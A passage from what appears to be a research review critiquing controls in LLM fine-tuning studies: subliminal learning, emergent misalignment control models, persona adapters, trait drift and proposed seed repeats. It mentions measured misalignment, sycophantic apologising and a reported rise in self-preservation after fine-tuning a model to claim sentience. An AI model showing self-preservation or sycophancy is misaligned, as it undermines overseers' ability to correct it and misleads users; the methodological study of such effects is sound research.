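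*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem. Models fine-tuned on data with no intended preference still changed how often they named particular animals, in no consistent direction. The more likely a model was to name an animal before fine-tuning, the more that probability fluctuated during training (r = 0.83 in one setting and 0.87 in another). A single correction for all traits would therefore be too large for some and too small for others.

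For twelve of their thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues used a closer control by also training each model on the same prompts with well-behaved answers. These control models showed almost no misalignment. They used the same seed for both runs, but one seed can have different effects on different answers, so training randomness could still explain a difference between the runs, contrary to what they argue. Schreiber and Goldstein similarly used models trained on secure code as their control, because even that training made models somewhat less aligned.

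### A control that was not neutral

*Persona Cartography* (2026) shows how much a control can change the interpretation. It trained adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, to raise or lower each of the Big Five personality traits in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. It also trained a control adapter by the same procedure, with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits.

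In a test of how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct apologised after a user wrongly told it that it had made a mistake, the control adapter had almost as large an effect as the adapter for high agreeableness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the untouched model apologises 30 per cent of the time, the control 50 per cent and the agreeable model 53 per cent. Agreeableness seems to add 23 points compared with the untouched model, but only 3 compared with the control. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the 3-point difference could be due to chance.

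Training a trait in opposite directions is another way to recognise drift. The same project derived a trait called initiative from patterns in the model's answers, then trained one adapter to raise it and another to lower it. Both made the model less cautious about what it claimed to know. If initiative itself caused that change, the two adapters should have had opposite effects.

Hunter and colleagues could apply this check to the seven traits they trained in both directions. For each measured trait, they could estimate drift as half the sum of the two effects, and the spillover due to the target trait as half the difference. The calculation assumes that training is equally strong in both directions.

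### The missing runs

Answering most of the open questions requires more fine-tunes like the existing ones. Each uses only 50 training examples, so most of the work is in testing.

| Open point | Extra runs |
|---|---|
| Seed noise in the spillover matrix | A second seed for all 24 traits in three models: 72 |
| Quirks of the example answers | New examples by a different writer for 12 traits in three models: 36 |
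| Drift | Opposite-direction runs for the other 17 traits in three models: 51 |
| Noise in the neutral baseline | Seven more neutral runs per model: 21 |
| Lasting bias of the judge | None: a second judge scores the existing answers |

The 180 new runs would require about 660,000 judged answers. The second-seed runs should come first, because they would show how much of the disagreement between models is noise. If two runs of the same model correlate at only about 0.7, most of that disagreement is noise and there is little model-specific spillover to predict. If they correlate at 0.95, the differences between models are real, and a forecast tailored to one model could in principle reach a correlation of 0.97.

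One repeat per trait would still not be enough to confirm a particular warning, such as that fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raises self-preservation by 1.10. The largest such effects in the paper come from five benign targets. Running four more seeds for each of these targets in all three models would take 60 runs, or 45 if the second seeds already exist. Each effect should then be compared with the neutral runs as well as with the untouched model.
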